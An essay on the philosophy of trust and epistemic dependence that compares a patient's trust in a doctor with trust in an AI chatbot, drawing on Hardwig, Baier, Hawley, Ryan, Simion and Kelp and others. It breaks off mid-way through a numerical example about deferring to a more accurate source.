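# How Trusting an AI System Differs from Trusting a Human Expert

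## Trust, reliance and why laypeople depend on experts

A layperson lacks the knowledge to judge an expert's claim directly, and everyone is a layperson about most things. An expert, such as a cardiologist or a tax lawyer, knows much more about a field than most people do and can apply that knowledge to new questions. People have long settled medical, legal and scientific questions by taking an expert's word. Many now put the same questions to generative AI systems, which compose answers in ordinary language. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes these systems as rivals to the search engine and as a frequent source of both personal and highly specialised advice.

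Suppose a patient taking one medicine wants to know whether a second is safe to take with it. A doctor wrongly says it is, and a chatbot gives the same wrong answer.

The doctor and the chatbot made the same mistake, but three questions about it may have different answers for each. The first is who is accountable for the error. The patient can go back to the doctor, ask for her reasons, complain to the body that licensed her and perhaps sue, but it is less obvious whom to approach about the chatbot. The second is whether the source meant what it said. The doctor presumably believed that the medicines were safe, whereas philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot believes or vouches for anything. The third is how the patient could have checked the advice. The patient could get a second opinion, look up the doctor's credentials or read the leaflet in the packet, and some of these checks carry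 over to software better than others. These differences don't settle the comparison in the doctor's favour, since doctors can be biased or unable to explain a judgement.

### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is not an error to believe someone without seeing the evidence, as the patient did, if there is good reason to think that person has it. By evidence he meant whatever counts towards establishing that a claim is true. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig held that B then has a good reason to believe the claim too, though a reason of an odd kind. B has evidence that A knows what she is talking about, because A has carried out the inquiry that the question calls for, but learning this about A does not strengthen the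 case for the claim itself. If B relies on A, who relies on someone else, the chain has to end with a person who holds the evidence.

Philosophers call B's position epistemic dependence, which means that B has good reason to believe something only because A has the evidence for it. B may never be able to do the inquiry, assess A's results or even understand them. Hardwig believed in this way that relativity physics was correct, though he had failed to master first-year calculus. He defended such beliefs by arguing that a complex culture holds far more knowledge than one person could acquire. If borrowed beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which would be a strange result and hard to live by.

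Hardwig denied that B's reasons are evidence for the claim. He argued that when two experts conflict, one expert's findings count against the other's, but B's opinion of either expert adds no evidence. A critic might object that a competent doctor's word is evidence, since it makes it more likely that the medicines are safe. Hardwig thought the disagreement mattered little, because most of his argument needs only the premise that B's reasons depend on A's.

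Hardwig thought the ideal of thinking for oneself, which he traced to Descartes and Kant, made people's beliefs worse. Under that ideal, a responsible patient should read up on the subject and then decide. Anyone can stop relying on experts in a few subjects, but a person who tried to do so in every subject would end up with crude and untested opinions. Patients who ask around about a doctor's reputation still depend on experts, since other doctors are best placed to judge. On this view, a layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can say whether it is a good one.

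Hardwig allowed that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who turns out to have a stake in the outcome, to be lying, to be unwilling to admit a mistake or to be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument themselves and so rely less on trusting the person making it. He thought laypeople should suspend belief, or admit to choosing on some nonrational basis, when experts are divided and ranking them doesn't help. This gives laypeople few ways to judge experts, and other philosophers have since proposed tests that laypeople can apply without expertise in the field.

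Experts are often laypeople themselves. Hardwig's example was a 99-author physics paper on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles. Around 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something through others, without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows it.

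The doctor in the two-medicines case is in a similar position. She almost certainly never ran a trial of the two drugs together; she relied on a reference work, whose compilers relied on pharmacologists. A chatbot might be one more link in such a chain. Marchal and colleagues start from Hardwig in the same way, and add that the AI systems people consult may draw on other AI systems. But Hardwig's formula requires the layperson to have good reasons to believe that the source has good reasons. The doctor's training and licence give the patient such reasons. It is unclear what would give them to a chatbot's user, or whether a chatbot has good reasons at all, or only a record of being right. Hardwig granted that a layperson can take every care and still believe something false, so the patient who believed the doctor was mistaken but not irrational.

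### What trust adds to reliance

Hardwig asked when belief is rational. But a patient who learns of the error may feel betrayed as well as misinformed, and the philosopher Annette Baier tried to explain why in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will behave in a certain way. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had overslept one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had no obligation to keep time for them. Someone who trusts another person depends on that person's good will, and so can be betrayed.

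Trust and reliance often occur together. Baier imagined a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves, but customers keep buying there because they have nowhere else to go. They may rely on the security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits, while also trusting the shopkeeper to want them unharmed. Similarly, a patient can rely on a doctor's fear of a lawsuit while trusting the doctor to care how the treatment turns out.

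Baier also noticed that when one person trusts another with something, they give that person some discretion over how best to look after it, within limits that both usually understand. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped those limits, even if she meant well. A patient who trusts a doctor with their health also leaves the doctor to decide which risks to mention, what to look up and when to refer the patient to someone else.

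Most philosophers now accept that trust is reliance with something added, an expectation whose failure can count as betrayal. They differ over what the truster expects:

- For Baier, and for Karen Jones in her early work, it is goodwill, to which Jones added that the thought of someone counting on her should move the trusted person to act.
- For the political scientist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, it is that the other party will take the truster's interests into account in order to keep a valued relationship going. He called this "encapsulated interest".
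- For Katherine Hawley, it is that the other party will keep a commitment, whatever the motive.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who habitually eats the leftovers relies on the colleague but has no grounds for complaint if one day there are none. But if the two have agreed to eat together, the colleague should apologize for not bringing lunch.

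All three accounts face counterexamples, many of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. A confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones herself later gave up the goodwill account, because "goodwill" covers too few cases if it means friendly feeling, and nearly any decent motive if it means anything broader. One counterexample to Hardin's account is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that they will stay and he can keep fantasising about them. He values the relationship, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. One counterexample to Hawley's account is a sailor in the water who trusted his rescuers to ignore their standing commitment to save officers first, and who felt betrayed when they kept it.

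Of the three accounts, Hawley's seems to fit expert advice best. A patient can feel betrayed by a careless emergency doctor whom they had never met before and will never see again. The doctor's role carries a commitment even though the two have no relationship or particular warmth between them. Hardin would describe the case differently. He thought that nobody could have encapsulated-interest relationships with large numbers of people, and that most people cannot fully judge the competence of their doctors or lawyers. On his view, third-party certification lets people rely on professionals whom they have no basis to trust in any strong sense.

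The choice of account matters a good deal for AI, since several accounts of trust seem to rule out trusting a machine at all. Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she described those agents as "natural or artificial".

### Having trust and deserving it

Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the party who deserves trust. People can trust a fraud or ignore an honest adviser, yet much writing on the subject treats trust and trustworthiness as the same thing. Summarising Hardin in *Trust in Society*, the sociologist Karen Cook remarks that much public worry about declining trust is really worry about a shortage of trustworthiness. The difference matters in practice because a campaign that made patients trust a bad source more would harm them.

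In *Trusting Experts?* (2025), Ezio Di Nucci argues that expertise requires trustworthiness, a claim he considers almost too obvious to be interesting, but does not require anyone's actual trust. A diploma is only evidence of expertise, so someone with real knowledge but no diploma may fully deserve people's trust and still fail to win it. The same goes for a brilliant researcher who communicates badly.

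If "expert" means someone who knows a great deal, expertise does not guarantee trustworthiness, and a layperson has to ask about both. An adviser corrupted by a drug company, for example, seems both expert and untrustworthy. Di Nucci replied that corrupt experts have sold their expertise and so no longer have it. That is a stretch, because a pharmacologist who takes bribes still knows which medicines interact, and the patient's difficulty is that this knowledgeable person is no longer honest.

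The possible counterexample to the link between expertise and trustworthiness that Di Nucci found hardest to dismiss was an imaginary future version of ChatGPT whose workings nobody can understand. He reasoned that if its advice is consistently reliable, people ought to trust it even without understanding it, and it is a trustworthy expert. If its advice is too easy to contest to be useful in making policy, because nobody knows why it gives that advice, then it is not a true expert. Expertise and trustworthiness go together in both cases, but he conceded that real systems might fall in between, being too capable for anyone to comfortably deny their expertise and too opaque for anyone to trust them easily.

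### How a language model produces an answer

Chatbots run on large language models. A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. To predict medical writing well, it has to capture a lot of medicine, and Marchal and colleagues note that the parameters end up storing a vast amount of information about the world, which people can draw out by asking questions.

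A model at this stage continues text rather than answering questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers. People or other models then rate its attempts, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also write principles for how the model should behave and use them to produce or grade training material. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

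OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example of such principles, describing the intended behaviour of the models behind OpenAI's products. Its stated goals include preventing serious harm to users and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. Such mixed aims are not unique to AI, since a doctor's professional code also serves both her patients and her profession's standing.

In the third stage, the chatbot is offered to the public. When the patient types the question about the two medicines, the chatbot's software usually places it after a system message, a set of instructions that the patient does not see. The software may also add results from a web search or a database. The model then generates its reply one fragment at a time, each depending on everything before it. Many current models write out long working before they answer, and they generate that working in the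 same way. The model produces the sentence "these are safe together" because its training and the text so far have made it a likely continuation. This process can be very accurate, but it can also produce false sentences that are as fluent as true ones.

Instructions can conflict, so AI developers rank them. OpenAI's published order puts its own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise wouldn't cover a medicines chatbot that a pharmacy chain built on the same model, because the chain would write its own system message.

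"Trusting the AI" may therefore mean trusting the model, the product or the provider. The model is the trained function. The product is what the patient uses, including its hidden instructions, search tools and screen. The provider is the company that trains the system or offers it to the public, and the pharmacy's chatbot would have one provider of each kind. A false answer about the medicines might come from a gap in the model's training, an outdated database in the product, or a provider's decision to release the product without testing it on such questions. Trust in a doctor has layers too, since a patient may have confidence in her, in the hospital that employs her or in the profession that admitted her. But the doctor can make a commitment of her own, and with the chatbot, the provider is the clearest candidate for that role. Jones counted firms among the things that have wills, so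 on her early account a patient could trust the company and merely rely on its model.

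## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

If trust is reliance plus an expectation that the other party can betray, a machine may be the wrong kind of thing to trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, defended this view against the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines said that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. The argument has two premises:

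1. Trust is fitting only towards someone who can act out of goodwill or take responsibility for meeting a commitment.
2. AI systems have no goodwill and cannot take responsibility.
3. People can therefore rely on AI systems, but trusting them is a mistake.

Ryan granted that much of what goes into trust also applies to machines. A passenger can be confident that a self-driving car will arrive, believe it competent to get there and be vulnerable if it fails. But someone whose computer won't start, or whose dog has torn up the couch, has grounds only for disappointment. Some theorists treat trust as only a prediction that someone will perform. Ryan replied, drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that people with the same evidence about someone's record ought to agree on how reliable he is, but may differ in whether they trust him. For example, former enemies who sign a peace treaty trust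 each other despite a terrible record.

Two arguments support the premise about AI systems. Goodwill requires that things matter to the agent, and Ryan argued that nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. Responsibility requires that the agent understand what others expect of it and be free to let them down for a good reason. For example, a person should break a friend's confidence if the friend reveals that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement.

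Ryan wrote about AI built for specific tasks and described its emotional displays as programmed responses. That description doesn't fit current chatbots, which take questions on any subject and give replies that no programmer wrote in advance. They also refuse some requests, which looks a little like the freedom that Ryan found missing. Still, a reply that a model learned to give may involve no more feeling than one that a programmer wrote. These differences make the premise harder to argue for, but they don't show that it is false.

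### Trust without goodwill

Some trust seems to require nothing from the person or thing trusted. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account, in which one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude. People can take this attitude towards objects, as when a climber trusts a rope and stops wondering whether it will hold. A patient who reads the chatbot's answer and swallows both pills without questioning it trusts the chatbot in this sense, and many patients trust their doctors in the same way.

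If Nguyen is right, not all trust is directed at agents. But this kind of trust can be foolish. A sensible climber inspects the rope, or buys it from a reputable maker, before she stops thinking about it. Koskinen separates whether people can feel trust towards an instrument from when they are justified in relying on it, and Nguyen's account is mainly about the first question.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, tried to show that AI systems can deserve trust. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they argue that a thing can have obligations because it has a function. A heart ought to pump blood, for example, because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and so explains why there are still hearts. An artefact's function can come from its designer's plan or from its history. A knife's designer meant it to cut, and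 people keep making knives because earlier ones cut well. If the two sources conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the history. On their view, a cancer-detecting system that cannot recognise ordinary tumours is untrustworthy even if it works exactly as its designer planned, because such systems owe their continued existence to finding tumours.

Their account avoids any claim about what AI systems feel. It also explains why different systems need different virtues. They suggest that credit-scoring software should be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve, while a complicated diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, since few of them could follow the explanation.

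Its implications for the two medicines depend on what chatbots are for. If people keep using chatbots because the answers are right, a chatbot disposed to give wrong answers about medicines is failing in its obligations. But if people keep using them because they are pleasant to talk to, a chatbot that gives a soothing false answer might be working properly.

Nyrup (2023) raised this kind of objection in *Trustworthy AI*, a commentary on their paper. Some systems are untrustworthy because they reliably fulfil a function that conflicts with the interests of the person relying on them. Another commentator, J. Adam Carter, gave the example of YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it could fulfil that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories.

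In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) accepted that such a recommender would be trustworthy, but only at keeping people watching. They compared it to a trustworthy gang member, who reliably carries out a murder when the boss orders one. Morality may give people reason to modify the recommender or stop using it, but on their view that does not affect how trustworthy it is. This is consistent, but it is little help to a patient who wants to know whether the chatbot is trustworthy as a source of medical advice. On their account, a chatbot whose only function was to keep users talking would breach no obligation by getting the medicines wrong.

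Nyrup proposed deriving an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. A chatbot that gives medical advice would then have obligations like those of other medical advisers, regardless of why it became popular. Kelp and Simion objected that machines have replaced people in factories without moral norms applying to them. But a welding robot has taken over only the welding, whereas norms about what to tell people are a large part of an adviser's role. Nyrup's proposal therefore seems better, at least for advice.

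Both accounts also face Dong-yong Choi's doubt about whether a function creates an obligation at all. Kelp and Simion answered that a functional item ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs has breached no obligation. That reply narrows the obligation, but it doesn't show that "ought" means the same for a satnav as for a doctor. A washing machine ought to spin, but if it doesn't, the owner's complaint is against the shop or the manufacturer rather than the machine.

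### Commitments inferred from conduct

If trust depends on commitments, as Katherine Hawley holds, patients need a way to tell what a doctor is committed to. They cannot see into the doctor's mind, so they infer commitments from conduct, such as holding a surgery, asking what else they are taking and calling back with test results. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whom Simion and Kelp quote, observed that people often trust others while knowing little about their psychology. A chatbot may also ask what else the patient is taking, and correct itself when challenged. If conduct is enough to justify attributing a commitment to the doctor, it is hard to see why the same would not be true of the chatbot.

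According to Ryan, Mark Coeckelbergh conceded that robots fail the usual criteria for trust, but held that they can still support a "quasi-trust" if they appear to people as social partners. Ryan called this misplaced trust. Herman Tavani imagined a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light while his wife urgently needs to reach hospital, and then resists his attempt to take the wheel. He would feel let down, but he admitted that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since it could not have acted otherwise.

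When a person acts as though she has made a commitment, her conduct is good evidence that she has, for two reasons that don't obviously apply to a chatbot. People know from long experience of one another what usually motivates such conduct, and she can expect to be held to the commitment and to face consequences if she fails. Without these reasons, a chatbot's conscientious tone is weak evidence of a commitment, since its training would favour that tone whether or not it had made one.

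Simion and Kelp consider whether a system's design could supply the commitment instead. A cancer-detecting AI might count as "committed" to finding tumours because its designers built it to find them. But then a badly designed system would have fewer commitments, which would make it easier for the system to meet them all. Hawley could reply that anyone who takes on a role also takes on its commitments. Simion and Kelp point out that nobody drew up a design for cancer-detecting systems in general, so it is unclear where the role's commitments would come from.

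They also object that Hawley's account lets people stay trustworthy by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that rejected every destination would break no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy. Companies can try to avoid commitments in a similar way by posting a notice that their chatbot does not give medical advice. Hawley's point about roles is stronger in this case, because a company, unlike a car, can choose a role. A pharmacy chain that offers customers a chatbot for questions about medicines has taken on part of a pharmacist's role, even if it posts such a notice.

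### Trusting the makers instead

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting an AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. *Foundation models for research* (2025), on the use of large general-purpose models in science, also reserves trust for people and their organisations, to keep it clear who is responsible. Ryan argued that eBay customers rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company to protect them from fraud. An airline passenger who gets poor service can resent the airline without resenting any particular employee.

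Kelp and Simion object that this view makes much of ordinary speech mistaken. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's wreck, and they seem to be talking about the cars. Kelp and Simion also worry that patients who are told they cannot trust a diagnostic system will refuse to rely on it, even where it detects a cancer better than doctors do. That is a reason to choose words carefully in a clinic, but it doesn't show that it makes sense to trust the system rather than only rely on it. Patients can also come to rely on a system by learning how often it has been right.

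A harder problem for the metaphor is that a chatbot's makers cannot promise as much as the makers of an ordinary instrument can. Koskinen illustrates the usual view of instruments with a bridge, whose users trust the engineers and builders who understood why it would stand. A chatbot's provider cannot predict how it will answer a particular patient's question, and nobody at the company considered whether the two medicines in that question are safe together for that patient. The provider can vouch for its work before release, such as which tests it ran, how often the model got questions about medicines wrong and whether it fixed the faults it found. It can also promise to keep watching for errors afterward.

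Similarly, a drug company can say how many people in its trials had a bad reaction, but not whether the next patient will, and a medical school vouches for its graduates without vouching for each diagnosis. But a patient who sees one of those graduates also has a doctor who has considered the question and takes responsibility for her answer. A patient who asks a chatbot may have no such person. The patient can therefore be right to trust the chatbot's provider without that trust covering the particular claim they are about to act on.

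The philosopher Fei Song suggested trusting the network of people and machines around an AI system if the people in it have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion answered that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every part of it meets that standard. A patient would also find it harder to complain to a network than to a company.

### Opaque systems in science

Koskinen argues that science has no adequate way to replace the person who understands the instrument. Like Hardwig, she starts from scientists' dependence on one another. They have to trust their colleagues not to fabricate data, cut corners or steal ideas, and to make acceptable trade-offs between different values and risks. Training, peer review and careful records keep this trust from being blind, though these safeguards also depend on trusting the reviewers and record-keepers.

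Instruments have fitted into this arrangement because somebody always understood them. A biologist who has no idea how her microscope works can trust the people who built it, and she could learn what they know. The philosopher Paul Humphreys contrasted this with a process that is "essentially" opaque, meaning that people, by their nature, cannot know everything relevant to how it reaches its results. Koskinen holds that many AI systems are opaque in this way even to their developers.

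One of Koskinen's examples comes from image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. Researchers designed a small patch of swirling colours that, when printed and placed in a scene, made classifiers label the scene as a toaster. It isn't entirely clear why this worked. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster but could easily miss a subtler mistake. No one could answer for any value judgements that might be built into how the classifier sorts its cases, either. She concludes that scientists now depend on systems that cannot take responsibility, and that no person can take full, informed responsibility on the systems' behalf.

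Koskinen's worry applies only when the AI's output is itself the justification for a claim. She sees no problem if a scientist uses an opaque system to come up with a hypothesis and then tests it by other means.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replied that human minds are opaque too. Suppose a neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to protein deposits in one region, describe her training on thousands of scans and cite her record of accurate diagnoses, but she cannot be sure that nothing else influenced her. If opacity ruled out trust, no scientist could trust another. Koskinen had already answered that scientists justify their claims in public, and that the justification doesn't depend on what went on in their heads. Peters thinks AI can meet the same standard with software that estimates which features of the input produced a result.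 Peters also thinks that developers who test such explanations in several ways can take responsibility for an opaque model.

Peters is right that demanding complete transparency would rule out trusting people as well. The comparison with the neuroradiologist is weaker. Her colleagues can look at the deposits and judge whether they support the diagnosis, but someone who reads the software's explanation of an AI's result also has to judge whether the explanation is accurate. Peters concedes that no single method of producing these explanations is foolproof.

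Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, denies that trust of this kind is necessary. The counterexample is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Experiments had established roughly 300,000 protein structures, and AI has now predicted more than 200 million. Nobody can fully trace how the network arrives at a shape, yet biologists use its predictions. Ortmann argues that this is justified if convincing evidence has shown that the system is reliable for that use, and if trustworthy researchers carried out the tests properly.

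AlphaFold2 can be tested this way. In a regular competition, organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, then compare the teams' predictions with the structures experimenters found. AlphaFold2 did far better than its rivals in 2020. A biologist can learn from such results how far off its predictions tend to be, without examining the network itself.

Ortmann's example shows that scientists can have good reason to rely on a system that nobody fully understands, but biologists still have to trust the testers to be honest and competent. A narrower form of Koskinen's argument holds, because nobody can vouch for how an opaque system reached a particular result, and accuracy tests don't show whether the value judgements built into it are acceptable. Predicting a protein's shape involves few such judgements, but deciding which patients to classify as high-risk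 involves many.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) draws a bolder conclusion from the same system, accepting that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge and dropping the assumption that such knowledge can never be strongly opaque. This extends Hardwig's suggestion that a group may know something that none of its members knows. In Hardwig's physics team, though, the evidence was at least spread among people who could each explain part of it.

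The chatbot could meet Ortmann's conditions, but it would be difficult. Pharmacologists know a good deal about which medicines interact, so testers can check a chatbot's answers. But AlphaFold2 receives its input in a standard form, while patients misspell drug names, leave out their kidney disease or mention a herbal remedy as an afterthought. A good score on neatly worded questions would not show that the chatbot answers patients' questions reliably.

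### Resentment after a wrong answer

An error alone does not justify resentment, even towards a doctor. If she checked a current reference work and it was wrong, her patient has reason to be upset but little reason to resent her. If she didn't bother to check, or hid her doubts to save time, she broke a commitment to take care, and the patient can reasonably feel betrayed.

Song objected that Kelp and Simion's account implies that an AI system can betray people, which she considered absurd. They replied that it may not be absurd. They suggested that the difference between trust and reliance may be a difference between two kinds of expectation. A person may predict that something will happen, or may hold that it ought to happen because some norm requires it. AI systems are subject to norms because they have functions, so people are entitled to expectations of the second kind.

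The patient can therefore complain of more than a failed prediction, because the chatbot's answer was wrong by a standard that applied to it. But resentment also involves the thought that the other party could have shown more regard for one's interests and chose not to. That thought fits the careless doctor, but it fits the chatbot only if the chatbot can have regard for someone. Ryan denied that it can, and the appeal to functions was meant to avoid having to show that it can. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* objects that this way of arguing applies the standards of human relationships to machines without defending the move. The objection has some force against a ban on the word "trust", but less when the question is about resentment, which already belongs to human relationships.

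*What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* allows people at most "epistemic trust" in AI, meaning trust in it purely as a source of information, and distinguishes this from trust in a doctor as someone who provides care. A patient who trusted the chatbot in this limited way should now have less confidence in its answers about medicines. Patients may well still feel betrayed, especially if they had stopped questioning its answers. That feeling is understandable, although it is directed at something that had made them no commitment.

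The patient can reasonably resent the provider. If the pharmacy chain advertised its chatbot for questions about medicines without testing it on dangerous combinations, it was careless in much the same way as the doctor who didn't look anything up. If it tested the chatbot thoroughly, published the error rate and told customers to confirm important answers with a pharmacist, the patient may have been unlucky rather than wronged.

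The doctor and the chatbot also differ in what can happen after a mistake. A doctor who learns of her mistake can apologise, and she is likely to check that combination for every later patient. The chatbot will probably produce an apology if the patient points out the error, but the conversation does not change the model's parameters. Another patient who asks about the same two medicines that afternoon may get the same wrong answer unless the provider has corrected it.

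## Whether an AI system counts as an expert, and how far to defer to it

Whatever a patient may feel about a wrong answer, they still have to decide how much weight to give the next one. People often settle this by comparing an AI system to something more familiar, such as a specialist or a thermometer. Such comparisons can involve three separate claims:

- An AI system is an expert in the same sense as a cardiologist or a tax lawyer.
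- It is an epistemic authority for a particular user if it is better placed than that user to get the answer right.
- It is an instrument if people use it to find things out, as they use a thermometer, whether or not it knows anything.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, treats expertise as absolute and authority as relative to another person. A pharmacy student may be an authority on medicines for her grandfather without being an expert, while two equally good cardiologists are both experts but neither is an authority for the other. Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which also requires that an authority be able and willing to help, and that the layperson correctly believe this. A brilliant pharmacologist who refuses to answer a patient's questions is therefore not an authority for that patient.

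*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can also rely on an expert without taking anything on her authority. A student who works through a mathematician's proof line by line depends on her for the proof but doesn't take her word that it is correct.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski counts even instruments such as thermometers and satnavs as authorities, according to Baril's review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*. Whether an AI system can be an expert is more controversial.

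### Whether expertise requires understanding

Some philosophers have argued that doctors are obliged to defer to an AI system that diagnoses more accurately than they do. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argued that accuracy alone does not make a system an expert. They drew on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it, and held that an expert needs abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, wrote that this understanding involves recognising that something is true, appreciating why its truth matters, and being able to act on it.

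A doctor who learns that two medicines are dangerous together accepts the finding, sees what it could mean for her patient and changes the prescription. A program that only assigns a probability of cancer to a scan does none of this. Chatbots are harder to classify, since they can explain why a combination is dangerous, apply the explanation to an unusual patient and suggest an alternative. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that a system can produce all of this text without understanding it. But then testing its answers could not show whether it is an expert, and a patient who only wants a correct answer has less reason to care whether it is one.

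Doctors don't always understand why their treatments work either. The philosopher Alex John London gives the example of lithium, which doctors prescribe to stabilise mood although they cannot explain how it does so. Kerasidou and Kerasidou respond to this example that medicine keeps looking for causes, for instance through randomised trials, while machine learning looks only for correlations. They follow Dylan Popowicz, who argued that a doctor's authority comes from the method of inquiry she has learned rather than from the doctor herself, and they conclude that medical AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice.

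This contrast applies better to a program that has learned only from scans than to a language model. A chatbot's training text includes reports of randomised trials and explanations of how drugs interact, so its answer about the medicines may be based on the same research as the doctor's. The chatbot took no part in that research, and the doctor probably didn't either, but her training taught her how to judge it.

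Ferrario and colleagues draw on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that people and their tools can think as one system. They argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. The AI alone can hold only "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice by IBME, the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics.

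The hybrid is easy to picture when a doctor uses a chatbot and can recognise a strange answer, but a patient at home contributes much less. Sometimes there may be no clinician involved at all. Kerasidou and Kerasidou report that NICE, which assesses treatments for the UK's health service, has approved a skin-cancer detection system that can work autonomously.

### What the comparison with experts is for

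Eloïse Boisseau disputes the common argument that because patients trust specialists whose reasoning they cannot follow, they should be equally willing to trust an opaque AI system. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), she denies that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts. In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also criticised people who present such systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses.

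Boisseau is right that opacity is not a reason to trust something, since horoscopes are opaque too. At most, the comparison between AI systems and human experts supports Peters's point that opacity alone is no reason to refuse trust.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, replied that people who draw the analogy want to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, and don't need to show that it is an expert. This makes the analogy easier to defend, because a system can be better placed than a patient to answer a question even if it doesn't understand the answer. It also makes the analogy less informative, because a layperson has to learn from other evidence, such as the system's track record, how much better placed it is and on which questions.

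Majszak and Sartori add that AI is a new kind of case, in which one thing may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Like an instrument, a chatbot is a product with settings and a version number. But unlike a thermometer, which measures only temperature, it takes new questions and adapts its answers to the person asking.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, prefers to avoid the word "expert". He suggests treating an AI system as if it were a person giving testimony in order to answer a particular question, while keeping track of how the two differ. For example, a patient could ask how far to believe a human adviser with the chatbot's error rate, without assuming that the chatbot believes anything. This pretence would be less useful for deciding whom to blame.

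### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have two main accounts of what a user should do with an answer from a source that really is better placed than the user to give it. They developed both accounts with human authorities in mind.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the idea of preemption to explain political authority. On his account, roughly, someone has authority over a person if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying than by weighing those reasons themselves. The order then replaces those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applied this to belief, partly to defend the teaching authority of institutions such as the Catholic Church. If a patient conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the doctor than by working it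 out alone, the doctor's belief should replace the patient's own reasons, and the patient should have believed the opposite if the doctor had.

The usual argument for preemption, which means replacing your own judgment with the expert's, is based on track records. If a doctor answers 90% of a certain kind of question correctly and a patient answers 70%, the patient will do best by adopting the doctor's answer every time, unless the patient can tell when the doctor is wrong. Preemption also stops people from counting a reason twice, as a patient would by adjusting a doctor's advice for kidney disease that the doctor had already taken into account.

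Arnon Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepted preemption, the idea that an authority's word replaces other reasons, but thought Zagzebski had copied too much from Raz's account of political authority. Christoph Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, rejected preemption as a "Hobbesian approach". He and others hold a total evidence view, on which people should treat an expert's word as a weighty reason and add it to those they already have. On this view, a patient who has read a warning in the leaflet should keep it in mind when the doctor says the medicines are safe, and should end up less confident than a patient who never read it.

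Kerasidou and Kerasidou report a different objection from Popowicz, that the right treatment depends partly on what the patient values, so the doctor's job is to help the patient see which reasons are good. Preemption could still be appropriate for narrower factual questions, such as whether two medicines interact.

### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and both answers are equally likely before anyone looks into it. A source gets such questions right 90% of the time and the user 70%, whichever answer is true. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Out of 100 questions, on average:

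- both are right on 63 (0.9 × 0.7);
- only the source is right on 27 (0.9 × 0.3);
- only the user is right on 7 (0.1 × 0.7);
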